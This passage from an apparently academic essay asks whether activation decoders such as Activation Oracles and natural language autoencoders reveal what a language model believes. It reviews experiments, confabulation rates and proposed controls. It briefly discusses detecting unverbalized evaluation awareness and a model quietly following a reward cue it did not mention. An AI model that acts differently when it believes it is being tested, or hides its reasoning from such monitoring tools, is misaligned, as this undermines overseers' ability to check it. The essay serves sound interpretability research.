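
Most evaluations are like the first row, where the two sources give the same answer.

The other two rows come from experiments in which Li and colleagues fine-tuned a network on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave the person's country, favourite food, favourite sport and other attributes. When the names and attributes were both made up, decoders that hadn't seen the biographies scored zero on all six attributes. In another version, the names sounded real but the attributes were shuffled, so they no longer fitted the stereotypes the names suggest. The decoders' answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched the shuffled facts the network had learned.

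They then trained the decoder on the made-up biographies. Averaged over the attributes, the trained decoder was right about 24% of the time when the network had also learned the biographies, and about 27% of the time when the network had never been trained on them. Some of these correct answers were luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers. But a decoder that reported only what the network had learned should have scored zero in the second case.

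These results undermine the two methods that Li and colleagues tested, and they make it risky to trust any decoder's factual answers without checking them. But they don't rule out that other decoders can get facts from the network. *Activation Oracles* reports that training on more varied tasks lets oracles recover biographical facts that exist only in a fine-tuned network's weights, and the secret words are similar evidence.

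Even when a method finds a model's secret word, researchers need to check that it wasn't a lucky guess. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted how often descriptions of one model mentioned another model's secret word. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it was the wrong word. Without that count, mentions of "book" in descriptions of the model whose secret word it was would have looked like a clear success for the method.

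Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a way to tell when to trust an oracle. For free-form answers, the best-calibrated measure of confidence was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. This measure helps identify answers that are noise, but it would help less with an oracle that consistently fell back on its own knowledge, since the oracle could give the same wrong answer twenty times.

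The answer can also come from the wording of the question. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the researchers therefore asked about evaluation and deployment with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also unreliable evidence that the concept is absent from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words, and studies oracles that fine-tuning has left with blind spots for particular concepts.

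### Descriptions that identify an activation without being true

A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation in words, without being asked a question, and a second model to rebuild the activation from that description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) rewarded the first model when the rebuilt activation was close to the original. Before this, both models were trained on summaries Claude had written of the text leading up to the activation, and a penalty then discouraged the descriptions from straying too far from the style of those summaries. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

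The reward depends only on whether the activation can be rebuilt from the description. Šekrst and Geld argue that even an incorrect description can make this possible, much as a nickname can identify a person without describing them.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained one autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. For another, it had Claude write false summaries for the practice stage. Claude then judged what share of the claims in the descriptions were plausible, given the text.

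| Practice summaries | Variation captured | Plausible claims before the reward stage | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders were almost equally good at rebuilding activations, even though one wrote descriptions that were almost entirely false. This is partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained using only the paragraph about the end of the text still captured 67% of the variation.

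Other autoencoders are more accurate, but not accurate enough to trust on any single claim. According to the same post, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 got 64% of its claims about a text's theme right and 24% of its claims about details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of their claims. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description from a Qwen autoencoder gave three different names, all wrong.

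Yet these descriptions contain a lot of information. Lek and colleagues gave them to another language model, without the text, and asked it questions about the text's topic, sentiment and grammar. It answered 79 to 86% correctly, and picked the real continuation out of ten at least 96% of the time. They also retrained autoencoders on three models and compared each description with one for a very similar text, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" instead of "Alice lent Bob a book". The right description became more useful than the wrong one as training went on, so the information wasn't just about the general topic. False claims and bad writing increased at the same time. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed about level.)

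All these checks compare descriptions with the text. A claim that the text doesn't support might still be true of the network, and anyone looking for beliefs is interested in such claims. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the descriptions mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit", a word that wasn't in the text yet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and steered the model along the difference between them. In about half the attempts, the model ended the line with the mouse theme instead.

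In a second case, a system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and pushed the model in the same way, it gave odd numbers much more often. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief, because the edit didn't name the numbers the model then wrote. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs. I find their objection to the word "belief" convincing, but the experiment is still far better evidence than a description alone, because it tested whether the model's behaviour changed.

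The same question arises for Anthropic's claim that these autoencoders detect when a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more signs of this belief in tests than in real use, and fewer when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that recorded how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same pattern. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In those two cases, the decoded content probably came from the topic of the text.

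### Does the decoder help predict anything?

An interpretationist might not care where a description comes from, provided it improves our predictions of the model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether descriptions do improve those predictions. They collected thousands of odd model behaviours from realistic conversations, then edited the prompts to find out why they happened. Gemma, for example, misread the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

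A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether each edit would change the behaviour. In one condition it saw only the conversation. In the others it could also use an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder on the model being studied. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same result.

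The tools affected the predictions, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. Their outputs usually mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly described one as causing the other for 0.6% of the edits that mattered. All three tools had done well at finding secrets that researchers had planted by fine-tuning, so they may be better at detecting something unusual than at explaining ordinary behaviour. A conversation also already reveals a good deal about what a model will do, so a decoder has less to add.

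### Strongly expressed content is easier to decode

If a decoder supplied all of the content itself, it shouldn't matter much how strongly the network expresses that content. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, found that it matters a great deal. They used the Jacobian lens, as Sutradhar and Roger did, to get a probability for each word v from an activation h. They chose a set V of words about direction, such as "left" and "up", and defined the loudness of that content as

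$$\text{loudness}(h)=\log\sum_{v\in V} p_{\text{lens}}(v\mid h)$$

Two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had to find their way through small mazes, writing out their reasoning before each move. Probes used single activations from the reasoning to predict which of four moves the model would choose if it had to stop reasoning there. A linear probe trained on random positions in GPT-OSS's reasoning was right 75% of the time at the loudest positions and 66% at random ones. For Qwen, the figures were 43% and 35%.

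The pattern remained after the researchers removed every direction word and the two tokens on each side of it, so it didn't arise just because the loudest positions were the ones where the model had just written "left". It also didn't arise because some positions were more informative in general, since the loudness of words about the maze's layout didn't predict how well the probes could decode direction.

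The decoded content could still have come from the model's upcoming answer, so Dimofte and colleagues trained other probes to predict whether the goal lay to the left or the right, using labels from the maze itself. In GPT-OSS, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 60% in the quietest tenth of positions to 91% in the loudest. The maze is in the prompt throughout, so if the decoder were working out the answer from a stored copy of the prompt, it is not obvious why its accuracy would rise so much at the loud positions. This is decent evidence that the network supplies the content there, although the goal's side and the next move often coincide, and the study covers one kind of task. Dimofte and colleagues do not claim that the models use what the probes decode.

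The lens could find where the information was available but was almost useless for decoding it. At GPT-OSS's loudest layer, the move it ranked most likely was correct 27% of the time, barely better than guessing.

### Four controls for a claim about belief

The studies above suggest four comparisons that researchers should make before claiming that a decoder has found a belief. Each removes a possible source of the content and checks whether the decoder still succeeds.

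| Control | What to do | Trivial decoding it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Train the same decoder on a copy with random weights | The decoder does the task itself, from text that any layer preserves | Associations between words that the real network learned |
| Fixed word vectors | Replace each activation with an average of static vectors | The wording of the examples gives away the label | Associations that depend on context or word order |
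| Decoder without activations | Give the decoder only the text and the question | The decoder knows the answer already or infers it from the prompt | Whose knowledge it was, when network and decoder agree |
| Network with a known false belief | Teach the network a falsehood and keep it from the decoder | The decoder reports the truth, or its maker's labels, whatever the network holds | A state that marks what the network has read and not what it believes |

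The first two controls test different things. A random network gives "Tripoli" and "Benghazi" unrelated activations, so training a decoder on one city doesn't help it decode the other. Static vectors put the two cities close together because people write about them in similar ways. A probe on the trained network could therefore do much better than one on a random network but no better than one on static vectors. That result would show that the network has learned which words are used in similar ways, but would give no reason to think it has learned more. The comparison with a random network is fair only if the decoder has the same limits on both networks, because a powerful enough alignment map can find an algorithm in either.

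For well-known facts, the third control is nearly impossible to pass. Any good language model that reads "Tripoli is in Libya" can tell that it is true, with or without another model's activations. Failing this control shows that the test was too easy, and the decoder may still have used the network. A linear probe can't be tested this way because it has no input without activations. The closest substitute is a classifier trained on the text itself.

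The false belief is the most informative of the four because the possible sources would produce different labels for it. If we teach a network that Tripoli is in Tunisia, a decoder that reads the network's belief should label "Tripoli is in Tunisia" true. The encyclopaedia decoder will label it false, and so will a decoder that relies on its own knowledge of geography. Researchers should also teach the network some new truths in the same way, as Slocum and colleagues did, so that a decoder can't succeed by recognising recently taught material.

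This control is also the hardest to set up, because researchers have to establish that the network believes the falsehood. Slocum and colleagues' probes didn't distinguish implanted claims from claims in the prompt that the model often abandoned. A decoder that labels both kinds of claim true would pass the control as most people would run it. To detect this problem, researchers need a second network that has been exposed to the falsehood just as often but rejects it, for example after training on documents that debunk the claim. The decoder has to give different answers for the two networks.
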